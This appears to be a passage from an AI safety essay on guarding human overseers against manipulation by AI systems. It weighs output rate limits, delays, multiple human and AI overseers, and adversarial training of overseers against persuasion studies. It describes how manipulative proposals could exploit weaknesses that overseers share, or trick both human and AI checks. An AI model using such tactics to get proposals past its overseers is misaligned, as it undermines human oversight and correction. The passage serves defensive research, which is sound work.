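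Such a limit would make the AI less useful. At 55 words every 92 seconds, a 3,000-word technical report would take 84 minutes to arrive. People who talked with the restricted AI also reported learning less from it. The limit could leave overseers without the facts they need to find a flaw in a plan, particularly if the learner chooses which facts to supply. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary influenced people only by choosing what they saw and when. Letting overseers decide what evidence to ask for would be safer, but they would need to know enough to ask the right questions.

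A waiting period might help too. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An overseer who returned to a decision after a long break would presumably be less influenced by the conversation. But nobody measured the effect after a day or a week, and few companies could wait months for each approval. Changing one's mind later also can't recover donated money or undo a plan that has been carried out.

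### Using several overseers

Suppose a manipulative proposal has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one overseer. If three overseers judge it independently and must all approve it, the proposal gets through once in 1,000 attempts. But the overseers may share a weakness. If 8 per cent of such proposals use a trick that fools everyone, and the overseers' other mistakes are independent, these proposals still get through about 8 per cent of the time. Adding more overseers with the same weakness would hardly change this.

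The persuasion results suggest that people are likely to share weaknesses. AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policy issues, and its advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants examined. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary also learned from the choices of one set of people and then steered another.

Combining human and AI overseers may work better. When Dezfouli and colleagues simulated their human-trained adversary against a simple learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when the adversary was trained on the algorithm itself. A trick designed for people might similarly fail on an AI overseer. But the studies of altered images show that people and machines share some weaknesses. If training rewarded the learner for satisfying both overseers, it would also favour tricks that worked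 on both. Developers could reduce that pressure by keeping one overseer's judgements out of the reward and using them only as a check.

Each additional overseer adds labour, and requiring unanimous approval blocks more harmless work. If three people each independently reject 5 per cent of good proposals, requiring all three to approve blocks 14 per cent. A majority vote would block less than 1 per cent, but a manipulative proposal would then need to fool only two of the three.

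### Training overseers to resist

Developers could also apply adversarial training to the overseers, by showing them manipulation attempts and explaining afterwards how each one worked. Hackenburg and colleagues' coaching doesn't test this, because they coached the persuaders rather than their audience. A general warning may not be enough, since in earlier research they cite, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

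A novice can learn to resist the ring attack in Go from an explanation, which gives some hope that overseers can learn to resist manipulation. If explaining a few cases of manipulation works as well, training overseers might take little time. A trick that depends on hiding the other square's rewards is also easy to describe once someone has discovered it. But manipulation may be harder to notice than the Go attack, which is visible on the board, because an overseer swayed by a persuasive argument may simply think the argument is good.

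The training would reduce usefulness mainly by making overseers too suspicious. As with a filter on an agent's actions, if manipulation is rare, overseers who distrust even a small share of honest messages will stop far more honest work than manipulation. The learner would then have to put more effort into proving that its honest work was honest, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

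Someone also has to produce the practice attacks. Dezfouli and colleagues' method would make this easier, since their adversary learned from a model of people and needed real participants only at the end. But overseers trained against a weak manipulator may be unprepared for a strong one, and developers who built a strong one would be creating the ability they are trying to guard against.
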